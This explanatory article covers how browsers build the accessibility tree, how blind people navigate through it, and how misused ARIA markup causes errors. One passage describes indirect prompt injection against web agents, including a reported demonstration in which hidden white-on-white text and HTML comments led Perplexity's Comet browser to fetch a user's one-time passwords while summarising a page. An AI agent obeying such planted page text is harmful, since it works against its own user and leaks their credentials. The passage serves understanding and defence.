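# The Accessibility Tree as an Interface for AI Agents and as a Route of Attack

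## What is the accessibility tree, and how does a browser build it?

An accessibility tree describes a user interface as a hierarchy of objects, each with a type, a name and a current state. Browsers and operating systems maintain it for programs that cannot work from the picture on the screen. Assistive technologies, the software and hardware that disabled people use to operate a computer, were the first to use it. A screen reader, for instance, turns the tree into speech or braille, so that a blind person can find a button named "Search" on a page and press it.

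AI systems now use the same tree. A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages, clicks, types and follows links to complete a task for its user, such as filling in a form or comparing prices. Many agents receive each page as text drawn from the accessibility tree, sometimes with a screenshot.

Early screen readers had no such tree and had to guess what was on the screen. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the technical standards that browsers follow, describes this guessing in *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* (2017). A row of labels near the top of a window was probably a menu, and a label with a border around it was probably a button. The screen reader used such clues to build its own "off-screen model" of the application. It sometimes guessed wrong, and an update to the application could require updating the screen reader too. Operating system makers then introduced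 accessibility APIs, interfaces that let an application report its controls and text and let other programs read that report and act on the controls.

### One form, from HTML to speech

Take a small sign-up form, written in HTML, the markup language of web pages:

```html
<form aria-label="Newsletter">
  <div class="row">
    <label for="mail">Email address</label>
    <input id="mail" type="text" required aria-describedby="hint">
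    <span id="hint">One message a month</span>
  </div>
  <input id="terms" type="checkbox">
  <label for="terms">I accept the terms</label>
  <button aria-label="Subscribe">➤</button>
</form>
```

The browser parses this text into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree in memory with a node for every element and every run of text. Scripts on the page can read the DOM and change it at any time. The browser draws the page from the DOM and the style sheets, and it also derives the accessibility tree, which for this form looks roughly as follows:

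```
form "Newsletter"
    text "Email address"
    textbox "Email address", required
        description: "One message a month"
    text "One message a month"
    checkbox "I accept the terms", not checked
    text "I accept the terms"
    button "Subscribe"
```

The tree omits the `div` because it only groups things for layout. Each remaining object has a **role**, or type, such as form, textbox, checkbox or button. Roles do not change as the user works. Most objects also have an **accessible name**, the short text that identifies them, and some have a longer description. A **state** is a condition that can change, such as "not checked". The specifications separate states from properties such as "required", which change less often, but treat them much alike. A **relationship** connects two objects. For example, the form is the parent of the checkbox, and the hint describes the text field.

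W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2024) has a long table that maps HTML elements to roles. A checkbox input becomes an object with the role "checkbox" and a checked state of true, false or mixed. A form becomes a landmark, a region that a screen reader user can jump to directly, only if it has a name. That is why the example has the attribute `aria-label="Newsletter"`.

The browser next hands the tree to the operating system's accessibility API, and the APIs differ:

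- **Windows** has the older Microsoft Active Accessibility (MSAA), which an interface named IAccessible2 extends, and the newer UI Automation.
- **macOS** has Apple's NSAccessibility protocol, which W3C's tables abbreviate to AX API.
- **Linux** desktops split the work. Applications expose their objects through the Accessibility Toolkit (ATK), and a desktop service, AT-SPI, collects them and relays them to screen readers.
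- **Android** represents the screen as a tree of `AccessibilityNodeInfo` objects and passes it to apps that the user has enabled as accessibility services.

The same name is therefore called `accName` in MSAA and `Name` in UI Automation. The macOS API, unlike the others, has separate fields for visible and non-visible names. According to W3C, a name that appears on the screen goes into `AXTitle`, and one that does not goes into `AXDescription`. "Subscribe" would therefore go into `AXDescription`, because a sighted visitor sees only an arrow.

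Finally, the screen reader fetches the object and reads it aloud as "Subscribe, button" or "button, Subscribe", depending on the product. If the user ticks the checkbox, the browser updates the DOM and the tree and sends an event through the API, and the screen reader announces the change. The screen reader can also send requests through the API to move the keyboard focus or press a button for the user. But it cannot rewrite the page's labels. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the ARIA standard gave assistive technology no way to change ARIA information directly.

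### What ARIA adds

HTML has elements for links, buttons and checkboxes, but not for every widget developers want, such as a collapsible tree of folders. Developers build that tree from plain `div` elements, style sheets and scripts. It looks and works like a tree on the screen, but a screen reader would find unstructured text, because a `div` has no meaning of its own.

Accessible Rich Internet Applications (ARIA) is a set of HTML attributes that developers can use to supply the missing roles, names and states. According to W3C's working draft *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026), an ARIA role that overrides an HTML element's own role changes the accessibility tree but not the DOM. ARIA by itself also does not change how the element looks or responds to a click. For example, adding `role="menuitem"` to a list item makes it a menu item to a screen reader, but it otherwise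 remains a list item. W3C wants developers to use ARIA only where HTML has no suitable element.

Browsers accept most of these declarations without checking them. They check that a role exists, and ignore invented ones such as `role="foo"`. They also fill some gaps with fallback values. For example, if the author of a custom checkbox forgets the `aria-checked` attribute, the checkbox enters the tree as unchecked, even if it looks checked on screen. But W3C explicitly says that browsers need not verify that an element with the role "checkbox" behaves like one. The tree therefore records what a page's authors declared, and those declarations are often wrong.

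### How the browser computes a name

An element can have several candidate names at once: its visible text, a label beside it, an ARIA attribute, a tooltip. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), also a draft, settles which one counts. Some roles may not have a name at all, and for those the browser returns an empty string. It also returns an empty string for a hidden element, with an exception that matters a good deal further on. Otherwise it works down an order of precedence and normally stops at the first source that yields text:

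1. **`aria-labelledby`**, which points to one or more other elements. The browser computes the text of each and joins the results in the order given.
2. **An embedded control's value.** If a checkbox's label reads "Remind me in [5] minutes", and the 5 sits in an editable field, the field contributes its current value to the checkbox's name.
3. **`aria-label`**, a string written directly on the element.
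4. **A native HTML label**, such as a `label` element for a form field or the `alt` text of an image.
5. **The element's own content**, for roles that allow it, such as buttons. This includes text that a style sheet inserts before or after the content, which appears nowhere in the HTML.
6. **A tooltip**, usually the `title` attribute.

The arrow button in the form has no `aria-labelledby` and is not a control inside another control's label, so the browser moves on to its `aria-label` and names the button "Subscribe". Without that attribute, the browser would have used the button's content and named it "➤", which would not help someone who cannot see the button. ARIA's designers intended this kind of replacement, but the label replaces the content entirely, and no step compares the name with what the button displays. A button that displays "Cancel" could therefore have the name "Subscribe".

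Real pages combine several of these rules. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) prints the markup of a text field whose `aria-labelledby` attribute points to a heading, so the browser builds the field's name from the heading's content. The heading displays "Total Weight (kg)" and an asterisk, the usual sign for a compulsory question. The asterisk has its own `aria-label`, "Required question", which the browser uses in its place. The field's accessible name is therefore "Total Weight (kg) Required question", a phrase that doesn't appear on screen. The field and its heading take up more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of the accessibility tree.

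The computation is recursive because a referenced element may contain other elements with their own labels. To prevent endless loops, the browser does not follow an `aria-labelledby` reference that it finds while already following another. The result is always a plain text string, without the markup for any headings, links or emphasis inside the label.

### What the browser leaves out

Browsers generally leave out of the tree whatever they can, for speed and simplicity. According to W3C's outline of the procedure, the browser includes elements that have a meaning in HTML, then elements with ARIA roles or attributes. It excludes hidden elements and everything inside them. It also excludes elements the page's author has marked as purely presentational, with `role="none"` or `role="presentation"`, but generally keeps their text. Finally, it puts back anything the user can focus or operate, because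 a keyboard user would be lost on reaching an object missing from the tree.

Because of this last provision, the browser ignores an author's presentational marking on an element that can receive keyboard focus and keeps the element in the tree. Some focusable elements are still left out. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, a page for people who write accessibility tests, shows a text field inside an element with `aria-hidden="true"`. The field is absent from the tree, but users can still reach it with the Tab key.

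The accessibility tree is only "roughly speaking" a subset of the DOM, as the 2017 specification puts it. Names in the tree can include text from style sheets, as described above. The attribute `aria-owns` lets an author move an object to a different parent in the tree without moving it in the DOM, so order and grouping can differ between the two. The tree also contains parts of the browser's own interface.

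Browsers do not all produce the same tree, so any statement about "the" accessibility tree of a page is slightly idealised. The Web Incubator Community Group (WICG), where browser developers draft new proposals, points out that the specifications do not fully define when an element should be left out. Browsers have filled the gaps in different ways, and the makers of assistive technology have had to work around the differences. One of the group's examples is the style `display: contents`, which removes an element's box from the layout. Its designers meant it to leave the element's meaning unchanged, but the web's standards process gave them no regular way to specify how a style should affect accessibility APIs.

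### Ways of hiding text

Web developers hide content for ordinary reasons. A collapsed menu should be hidden from everyone until someone opens it. MDN's *ARIA* reference, a standard resource for web developers, recommends `aria-hidden` for hiding decorative icons and duplicated text from screen readers only. Developers also add text that a screen reader speaks but the screen does not show, such as "opens in a new window" after a link. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives the usual style rule for this, which shrinks the element to one pixel by one pixel, cuts off whatever overflows, and moves the element 10,000 pixels to the left.

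Whether sighted people see a text is therefore separate from whether the tree contains it, and both depend on the technique used. Under W3C's test for visibility, content is visible if making it fully transparent would change any pixel that the user can see or scroll to.

| Method | Does a sighted person see the text? | Does the tree carry it? | Basis in the specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| `display:none` | No | No, unless another element refers to it | Stated |
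| `visibility:hidden` | No | No, unless another element refers to it | Stated |
| `aria-hidden="true"` | Yes | No, unless another element refers to it | Stated |
| Zero opacity | No | Yes | Stated |
| Clipping to one pixel | No | Yes | No rule excludes it |
| Off-screen position | No | Yes | Stated |
| Text in the background's colour | No | Yes | No rule excludes it |
| Covering by another element | No | Yes | Stated |
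| HTML comment | No | No | Neither an element nor a text node |
| HTTP header | No | No | Not part of the DOM |

A note in W3C's naming specification directly covers six of the ten rows. According to the note, content with `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` or `aria-hidden` counts as hidden, but browsers still expose text that has zero opacity, is off the screen or is behind another object. The note also says that transparent text can still be selected and copied.

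The other four rows are inferences, though safe ones. Browsers include text by default, and the specifications list neither colour nor clipping as a reason to leave it out, so the tree includes white text on a white background and clipped text. Comments, the notes that developers leave for each other in HTML, are in the DOM but not in the tree, because the browser makes accessible objects from elements and takes their names from text nodes and attributes. HTTP headers, the metadata that a server sends before the page, never enter the DOM.

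An example from W3C illustrates the exception in the first three rows. A page contains a heading with the text "ACT rules" and the style `display:none`, so nobody sees it and the browser leaves it out of the tree. A second, visible heading reads "Accessibility Conformance Testing rules" and has an `aria-labelledby` attribute that points to the first. In the tree, the visible heading has the name "ACT rules", which comes from the hidden heading.

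W3C deliberately permits this so that developers can write a label for screen reader users without finding room for it on the page. If the referenced element is itself hidden, the browser uses all the text inside it, but if the element is visible, the browser skips any hidden parts. A native HTML label works similarly, so a hidden `label` element can still name its text field. Determining what text a page exposes to a screen reader therefore requires checking the computed names, not just searching for elements with `display:none`.

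### Who can write to the tree

The site's owner controls most, but not all, of a page's accessibility tree. The browser builds the tree from the current contents of the DOM, and on a typical page those come from many contributors.

Text that users post in comments, reviews or product listings enters the accessibility tree with the rest of the page. Most sites strip markup from these posts, so users cannot add ARIA attributes or invisible styling. But when a site invites users to describe the images they upload, they can write accessible names directly.

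Advertisements usually sit in an `iframe`, a frame that holds a separate web page. W3C's HTML mappings assign these frames an object type in each platform API, and the advertisement's own objects are below the frame's object in the tree. Browsers prevent scripts inside the frame from reading a surrounding page that belongs to another site, but a program that reads the whole accessibility tree gets content from both the advertisement and the surrounding page.

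Third-party scripts have more power than commenters or advertisers whose ads run in frames. A site owner who installs a chat window, a visitor counter or an accessibility overlay (a script that tries to repair the page's accessibility in the visitor's browser) lets outside code run with the page's full authority. That code can rename any button with a single line of JavaScript. A browser extension can do the same on every site where the user has given it access, and the site's owner has no say in it.

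W3C's ARIA 1.3 draft gives scripts another channel, a function named `ariaNotify` that sends a message to be announced to the user without placing any text on the page. By default, the draft lets embedded frames call the function too, although a site can switch it off.

Accessibility APIs carry descriptive properties, states, events, possible actions, relationships and textual content, but nothing in the tree identifies who wrote a text. A frame marks a boundary between documents, but within a single page, a stranger's review and the site owner's instructions are the same kind of object.

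The accessibility tree can differ from what people see on the page, as the table above shows, but people who write about the tree sometimes overlook this. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) recommends it over separate text copies of a page, arguing that the browser builds it from the same page that people see, which leaves "nothing to cloak". W3C acknowledges, both in its privacy note for ARIA and in *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2*, the finished version of the standard, that an author can present different information to users of assistive technology than to everyone else. W3C raises this out of concern for disabled people's privacy, because a site could plant content that only a screen reader user would come across, watch who responds to it, and so learn which visitors are using a screen reader.

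For web agents, the same gap allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, such as a review or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Vardanyan describes a demonstration by browser maker Brave's security team against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The team hid instructions in places such as white text on a white background and HTML comments. When the user asked only for a summary of the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. An accessibility tree would also have included the white text, but not the comments, which could work only on an agent that reads the HTML itself.

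## How do blind people use the web through the tree?

A screen reader turns the accessibility tree into a sequence. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) describes how NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, copies each page's tree into a buffer in memory. The user moves a cursor through this copy with the keyboard. The up and down arrow keys usually step between neighbouring elements in the order of the HTML source, and the screen reader speaks each element's text, type and state, according to *More than Meets the Eye* (Borodin, Bigham and colleagues, 2010). The left and right arrows read the text letter by letter. Sighted visitors can look straight at the middle of a page, but someone listening from the top may first have to sit through the menu, a row of links and an advertisement.

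Experienced users save time by speeding up the voice. Some people who have been blind from birth and grew up with synthetic speech can follow up to 500 words a minute. A braille display is an alternative, especially for deaf-blind people, but it typically shows only 40 to 80 characters at a time, so its users also have to read the page in sequence.

### Jumping instead of listening

Most blind users also skip parts of a page. *A Research Framework and Initial Study of Browser Security* (Lau and Peterson, 2023) cites a study in which Theofanos and Redish watched sixteen blind people use websites. Most of them "scanned" by listening at high speed and jumping between headings and links, much as sighted people skim text instead of reading every word.

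Screen readers have single-key shortcuts for moving around a page. In the products that Borodin and colleagues describe, H moves to the next heading, B to the next button, E to the next text field and X to the next checkbox. Holding Shift reverses the direction. Users can also open a list of all the links on a page, or search for a word. The shortcuts depend on the roles in the tree, so H skips a heading that a developer has made with large bold text but not marked up as a heading.

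WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, regularly asks screen reader users about these habits. For WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), it collected 1,780 responses in July and August 2026. One question asked what people do first to find information on a long page:

| First step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Move through the headings | 67.8% |
| Use the Find feature | 12.5% |
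| Read through the page | 9.7% |
| Move through the links | 6.7% |
| Move through the landmarks | 3.4% |

The share of respondents who start with headings has fallen slightly since 2024, when it was 71.6%. Very few start with landmarks, though 28.3% use them often or whenever they are available. The sample was not controlled, and 57.8% of respondents rated themselves advanced users. Advanced users start with headings far more often than beginners (72.1% against 41.4%), so the survey may overstate how much screen reader users in general rely on headings.

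When the headings don't help, people improvise. Borodin and colleagues collected their strategies from several user studies, without measuring which work fastest. Many users memorise positions, such as the third and fourth text boxes on a familiar page being for the user name and password. On a shopping site, the price often comes just before the "add to cart" button, so a user can press B to find the button and then step back to the price. Users can also guess that an unlabelled field between "Street Address" and "City" is probably the second line of the address. Some users press an unlabelled button to find out what it does, which is risky because it might, for example, delete an email. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same mixture of stepping and jumping.

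Many sites have a hidden "skip to main content" link for screen reader users, but developers often fail to maintain these links. In an early WebAIM survey that Borodin and colleagues cite, only 22% of respondents used skip links whenever they were available. Some who avoided them had met too many broken ones, and others were afraid of missing something important.

Pages that change are harder still. Suppose a user submits a form with a wrong postcode, and an error message appears above the form. A novice who hears nothing new may conclude that the form did not submit, while an experienced user knows to look for an error message. That strategy fails on sites that keep every possible error message in the page and only hide them visually, because the screen reader may also read out the messages that do not apply. ARIA lets developers mark such changes for announcement, but it helps only where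 they have used it. The problem has persisted since 2010. *Coral* (2026), a paper about describing interface changes to screen reader users, cites earlier findings that users cannot always tell whether information is absent, has changed or is merely inaccessible.

### How much time do bad pages cost?

Lazar and colleagues asked 100 blind people to record their frustrations on the web in time diaries. On average, they reported losing 30.4% of their time to frustrating situations. The most common cause was a page layout that made the screen reader's speech confusing, followed by conflicts between the screen reader and another application, badly designed or unlabelled forms, and pictures without alternative text. Misleading links, inaccessible PDF files and screen reader crashes tied for fifth. Participants tended to keep trying rather than give up, which may partly explain why they lost so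 much time. The researchers judged most causes fairly simple for web designers to fix.

Later surveys show that barriers remain, but they did not time anyone, so they cannot show whether users now lose a smaller share of their time. Intopia's *Assistive Technology Survey Results 2025 Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 218 people in Australia and New Zealand. Of the screen reader users who answered, 98% face accessibility barriers. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 85.6% of respondents expected PDF files to cause them significant problems, up from 75.1% in 2019. Only 32.2% thought web content had become more accessible over the previous year, while 44.9% saw no change and 22.9% thought it had become less accessible. Most (83.9%) said better websites would help more than better assistive technology.

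### What do the guidelines cover?

The main standard for accessible websites is W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable criteria at three levels, A, AA and AAA. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) tested how well WCAG 2.0 matched the problems that blind people have. The researchers gave 32 blind screen reader users everyday tasks, such as booking concert tickets, on 16 websites. Ten participants evaluated each site, talking aloud as they worked and rating the severity of each problem. The researchers counted 1,383 instances of problems and looked for a WCAG criterion that clearly applied to each.

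WCAG 2.0 covered only 50.4% of the problems. The older WCAG 1.0 covered 43.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier study of WCAG 1.0, Rømen and Svanæs found that it covered 27% of problems, but they tested seven users on two sites. Britain's Disability Rights Commission found that it covered 55%, using 913 tasks on 100 sites and participants with a range of disabilities.

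Many of the problems that WCAG 2.0 did not cover concerned finding content. In 187 cases, content was missing from a page where users expected it or appeared on a page where they did not. For example, participants looking for driving tips on a motoring association's site were surprised to find them under "Learn to Drive". In another 86 cases, irrelevant material came before the content that the user needed, and WCAG 2.0 covered only 39 of these. It has a criterion for skipping blocks that repeat across pages, such as menus, but none for skipping a long introduction that appears on only one page.

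Sighted people have these usability problems too, but Power and colleagues point out that WCAG already covers some usability matters, such as helping users to identify errors. They also cite earlier research in which blind users rated the problems they shared with sighted users as significantly more severe. That fits with how a screen reader works, since a sighted person can glance past an irrelevant paragraph but a listener has to hear some of it before deciding to skip.

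In 8.4% of all cases, the user had a problem even though the page met the relevant WCAG 2.0 criterion. The largest group of these cases involved unclear links. Of the 117 problems with link destinations, 41 occurred on pages that met the criterion for describing a link's purpose.

Power and colleagues also found that sites conforming to WCAG 2.0 did not have significantly fewer problems than other sites. This is limited evidence against the guidelines, because few sites fully conformed. A wide search found just one site at level AA and one at AAA, and the researchers counted three sites as conformant although each had failed one criterion once. By the paper's counts, the seven sites treated as conformant averaged about 59 problems each, against 108 for the other nine. With one outlier removed, sites that violated more of the criteria also had more problems per user (a correlation of 0.54).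 Conformance may therefore help a good deal, even though the guidelines don't cover about half of the problems users have. W3C has since published WCAG 2.2, to which the 50.4% figure does not automatically apply.

### Why can a page pass automated checks and still be hard to use?

Automated checkers test only part of WCAG. They can detect that an image has no alternative text, but as Borodin and colleagues point out, they cannot judge whether the text is meaningful or whether a decorative image needs any. They are still useful for finding plain errors, and WebAIM's scan detected such errors on 95.9% of a million home pages. But a page with no detectable errors can still have a confusing order or a button with the wrong name.

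In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad used software to visit 2,061 websites and found 1,058 cookie notices, the banners that ask visitors for permission to track them. The software recorded what NVDA would say on each site and ran two common checkers, WAVE and Google's Lighthouse. Pages with a cookie notice averaged 88.5 out of 100 on Lighthouse, and NVDA could read 95% of the notices. But only 37% of the notices had a heading or title, and only 42% had buttons with descriptive labels. Neither checker flags most of these failures.

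Some faults appear only after the visitor does something. After the software accepted the cookies, Lighthouse found 184 more sites without a main landmark, about one in five of the sites where accepting worked. According to the researchers, the cookie notice had contained the page's only main landmark, so closing it removed the shortcut to the main content. A checker that runs only when the page loads would miss this.

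Human testers can catch more, but they disagree. Power and colleagues cite an experiment by Brajnik and colleagues with 22 expert and 27 non-expert evaluators. For half of the WCAG 2.0 criteria, the evaluators did not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms. Borodin and colleagues cite a comparison which found that developers test a page better when they try it with a screen reader. However, screen reader users are so used to working around faults that they do not always notice one unless it stops them from finishing their task.

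### Judging trust by ear

Sighted people rely heavily on appearance to decide whether to trust a page. Lau and Peterson cite findings that a site's look and feel is often the most important factor. Vision Australia (2025) notes in its advice on scam emails that clues such as messy layouts, dodgy logos and strange formatting are harder to catch by ear. *An analysis of screen reader users' susceptibility to phishing*, a thesis based on a user study, adds the lock icon that browsers display next to a secure site's address. The table compares such cues with what the accessibility tree contains. The right-hand column is mostly inference from how browsers build the tree.

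| Cue | What reaches a screen reader user |
|---|---|
| Messy layout, odd fonts | The text, roles and order, but not the overall look |
| Logo | A name, if the author supplied one; a forged logo can have the same name as the real one |
| Colour and size of a button | No difference in role or name, although many screen readers can announce text colours on request |
| Lock icon | Part of the browser's own interface, outside the page that the user is reading |
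| Web address | The full text, but small differences may be inaudible |
| Spelling and punctuation | The full text, with errors that are often easy to hear |

Losing the visual cues may not make people easier to deceive. Phishing messages, which pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money, copy logos and layouts because people trust them. In an online survey for *F for Fake*, 224 people detected about 80% of phishing messages but found those with logos significantly harder to detect. The researchers expected that blind users might be more vulnerable, but found in interviews that these users had robust ways of spotting phishing by reading carefully. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, calls blind users less susceptible, because most attackers do not write with them in mind and so leave clues that are obvious by ear.

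That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Interviews can show how people recognise phishing, but they don't measure how often people fall for it. The argument would also fail against an attacker who did write for screen readers, for example by giving a fake page convincing accessible names.

In *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024) watched 21 people go through suspicious messages in their own email accounts, on their own devices. Eighteen used screen readers and three used magnifiers. Participants listened for misspellings, strange punctuation and sender addresses full of random letters and numbers. They also noticed requests that did not fit their lives, such as an offer of car insurance to someone who cannot drive. Some scammers put the whole message into an image to get past spam filters, and one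 participant found this suspicious because the screen reader had nothing to read. Still, six of the 21 said they had been victims of phishing or spam, and more than 70% had never been trained to detect it.

Web addresses are especially hard to check by ear. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how screen reader users log in to their accounts, found pairs of different addresses that screen readers pronounced alike. Users can have an address spelled out letter by letter, but they first need a reason to suspect it.

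### Warnings that get lost in speech

Email services and browsers try to supply that reason with warnings, most of which rely on visual design. Lau and Peterson describe how browsers block a dangerous site with a full-page warning that uses colour, icons and the size and position of buttons to steer people towards the safe choice. Sighted users of Chrome followed warnings about insecure connections much more often after Google made the safe option visually prominent, but a screen reader conveys little of that emphasis.

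Gmail's warnings have had more basic faults. Yu, Ashok and colleagues, in *Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators*, worked with 41 people with visual impairments and found that they often missed warnings in the header of an email. One warning was a red question mark in place of the sender's picture, with an explanation that appeared when the user moved the mouse over it. Some warnings lacked the link or heading markup that would have let screen reader users jump to them. The researchers then built a version with a bell sound, a warning laid over the message and a shortcut key for details. More participants noticed this version, and it helped them detect more of the real phishing emails.

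In that test, participants acted as a manager's assistant and sorted email that was not their own. Sharevski and Zeidieh wanted more natural conditions, so they asked participants to open messages in their own spam folders. They secretly arranged for each participant to receive a genuine account message from Amazon that Gmail tends to mistake for phishing. Fourteen of the 19 Gmail users encountered this message with a warning banner.

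Screen readers could read the banners, but many participants missed or ignored them until the researchers pointed them out. At high speech rates, participants could not tell where the warning ended and the email began. One said the button label "Looks safe" means little to somebody who cannot look. Several heard their screen reader say "phishing" before the sender's name, although the word was not in the visible banner. Gmail had apparently added it for screen reader users, but it did not help much because they were listening for the sender and subject and did not expect it. Participants wanted a short notice that Gmail had marked the message as phishing, with the option of pressing Tab to hear why. One suggested naming the clue, such as "arnazon" in place of "amazon".

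The study was small, some participants were acquaintances of the researchers, and nearly all the messages came from spam folders. It shows how warnings fail, but not how often those failures lead to harm.

### Manipulation that differs between screen and speech

Designers can also mislead people without forging anything, by making one choice easier than another, as cookie notices commonly do. Of the 1,002 notices in Clarke and Mehrnezhad's sample that offered a choice, 353 gave the accept option more visual weight, usually with a filled or coloured button beside a plainer one for refusing or changing settings. The choice matters because accepting raised the average number of tracking requests per site from 43.4 to 218.5, while rejecting left it almost unchanged at 44.5.

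Someone who hears "Accept, button" and "Reject, button" isn't influenced by the buttons' colours. But the notices that emphasised the accept option were also less likely to have a title and descriptive buttons, and they were harder to use with a keyboard. A listener can also use a page without learning that there was a choice to make, because the notice may come late in the reading order. A sighted visitor usually sees a cookie notice immediately, even at the bottom of the screen, but only 39% of the notices came up within the first 30 words that NVDA read. On half of the sites with a notice, NVDA read more than 100 words before mentioning cookies. A notice's position on the screen did not significantly predict how early NVDA reached it.

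Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite research by Lewis and colleagues, among others, which found that accessibility barriers can work as deceptive design even when nobody intended them to. Screen readers expose some hidden manipulations but make others worse by making people go through a page in order. The cookie study had no human participants and tested only home pages with one screen reader, so it found opportunities for deception but did not show that anyone was deceived. Its test for button labels was strict. A plain "Accept" failed because it did not mention cookies, although a listener who had just heard the notice would probably understand it. Still, notices whose design broke British consent rules passed less often than those that complied (31% against 54%).

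The fixes would not require any visible change. A notice can stay a small box in the corner of the screen and still have a heading, clear button names and an early place in the reading order.

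## Why do pages with more ARIA tend to have more errors?

Adding invisible markup can also make a page worse. When WebAIM (2019) first scanned a million popular home pages for accessibility errors, pages with ARIA attributes averaged 26.7 more errors than pages without. The gap has persisted in WebAIM's annual scans since then. Most of it probably exists because large, complicated pages have more ARIA and also more of everything else that can contain errors. Some web consultants attribute the gap to ARIA itself. Misused ARIA can cause faults, but the scan counts few of them.

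### How ARIA goes wrong

ARIA adds no behaviour of its own, so a developer who declares a button has to make it work like one. In W3C's *Read Me First*, the opening page of its guide for developers, the first principle is that "a role is a promise". Take this example:

```html
<div role="button" onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</div>
```

The tree contains a button named "Place order", just as it would for a real button. But a `div` cannot receive keyboard focus by default, so the Tab key skips it, and Enter and the space bar don't press it. Some screen readers can still trigger the click through the accessibility API, but a sighted person who cannot use a mouse may have no way to place the order.

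The developer could add `tabindex="0"` and a script for both keys, or could use the HTML element:

```html
<button onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</button>
```

The browser supplies the role, focus and keyboard behaviour of a native HTML element, which is why W3C recommends using one wherever it does the job, a rule quoted in the Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Why ARIA Usage Is Increasing, But Accessibility Isn't Improving* (2025). W3C also warns that "No ARIA is better than Bad ARIA". But ARIA can usefully add to a native element without replacing anything. In `<button aria-pressed="false">Mute</button>`, the attribute indicates that the sound is still on, which the word "Mute" leaves unclear.

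Another common fault hides something that people can still reach:

```html
<div aria-hidden="true">
  <a href="/basket">Basket</a>
</div>
```

The Tab key still stops on the link, as it does on the hidden text field in W3C's example, and a screen reader user may hear nothing there. This can happen when a script hides the main page behind a pop-up dialog but leaves the keyboard focus on the page. Chrome now ignores `aria-hidden` on a region that still contains the focus, according to ZURB's *WebAIM* (2026), a design newsletter.

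Labels go wrong when they contradict the visible text:

```html
<a href="/returns" aria-label="Delivery information">Returns</a>
```

A developer could produce this by copying a neighbouring link and changing only the text. A screen reader user hears "Delivery information" and has no sign that the link leads to returns. People who control their computer by voice can have trouble too, because they say "click Returns" and the software may look for that name in the tree and not find it.

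A reference to a missing element has a milder effect:

```html
<span id="phone-label">Phone number</span>
<input type="text" aria-labelledby="phone-lable">
```

Because of the misspelling, the browser can't find the text it needs for the name, so the field remains unnamed, just as it would without the attribute. Hack for LA, a volunteer group that builds civic software, found a broken reference around the "Login" link on its own site. It pointed to a description called "popup-1" that did not exist in the page. The link kept its name, so users lost only the description.

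Menus cause more trouble, partly because the word means different things to web designers and to the authors of ARIA. Designers call any list of links at the top of a page a menu. In ARIA, a menu works like the File menu of a desktop program. Its entries need the role `menuitem` or a similar one, and the user moves between them with the arrow keys. Many developers declare the menu and leave out the rest:

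```html
<ul role="menu">
  <li><a href="/coats">Coats</a></li>
  <li><a href="/shoes">Shoes</a></li>
</ul>
```

This was a usable list of two links until the developer added the role. The tree no longer contains a list, the menu has no menu items, and a user who presses the arrow keys as if in a menu gets no response. Roselli (2017), in *Don't Use ARIA Menu Roles for Site Nav*, warns that one missing or misplaced role can make navigation unusable for the people it was meant to help. The usual fix is to delete the role. Hack for LA's *ARIA menu* (2026) reproduces this advice from the documentation of WAVE, WebAIM's automated checker.

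States can also become false after the page has loaded. W3C's *Notes on ARIA Use in HTML* (2018) gives the example of a folder with `aria-expanded="false"`. A script must change the value to `true` when the user opens the folder, or a screen reader will announce the open folder as collapsed. CSS-Tricks lists a more disruptive mistake, putting `aria-live="assertive"` on the body of a page, which makes the screen reader interrupt the user to announce every change on the page.

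All these pages look normal to a developer using a mouse. *State of HTML 2026で見る、Webアクセシビリティの現在地* (Nakamura [中村], 2026) reviews a survey that asked web developers which screen readers they use for testing. A third answered "none", and the most common answer, at 38%, was Chrome's developer tools, which are not a screen reader.

### What the WebAIM Million counts

Every February, for its WebAIM Million scan, WebAIM loads the home pages of about a million leading websites, lets their scripts and styles run, and checks the resulting DOM with WAVE. It leaves out pages that return an error or have fewer than ten elements. An "error" in the results is a barrier that notably affects users and very probably breaks WCAG at level A or AA.

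WAVE checks the page after scripts have run, so its results include ARIA inserted by frameworks, third-party widgets and accessibility overlays. Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026) reports that W3C has warned site owners against misusing ARIA to suit AI agents.

WebAIM (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. According to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), the same report found more than 133 ARIA attributes per page, and an average of 59.1 errors on pages with ARIA against 42 on pages without. *The WebAIM report says accessibility is getting worse* (2026) reports that 82.7% of the pages used ARIA, and weighting the two averages by that share gives 56.1, which matches the overall average.

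The table shows six of the eight scans.

| Scan | ARIA attributes per page | Errors per page | Extra errors on pages with ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 22 | 59.6 | 27 |
| 2021 | 48 | 51.4 | 24 |
| 2023 | 77 | 50.0 | 22 |
| 2024 | 89 | 56.8 | 15 |
| 2025 | 106 | 51.0 | 30 |
| 2026 | 133 | 56.1 | 17 |

The years are not perfectly comparable. WebAIM (2024) switched to a different list of top sites and made WAVE's tests more comprehensive. It noted that both changes might account for some of that year's results.

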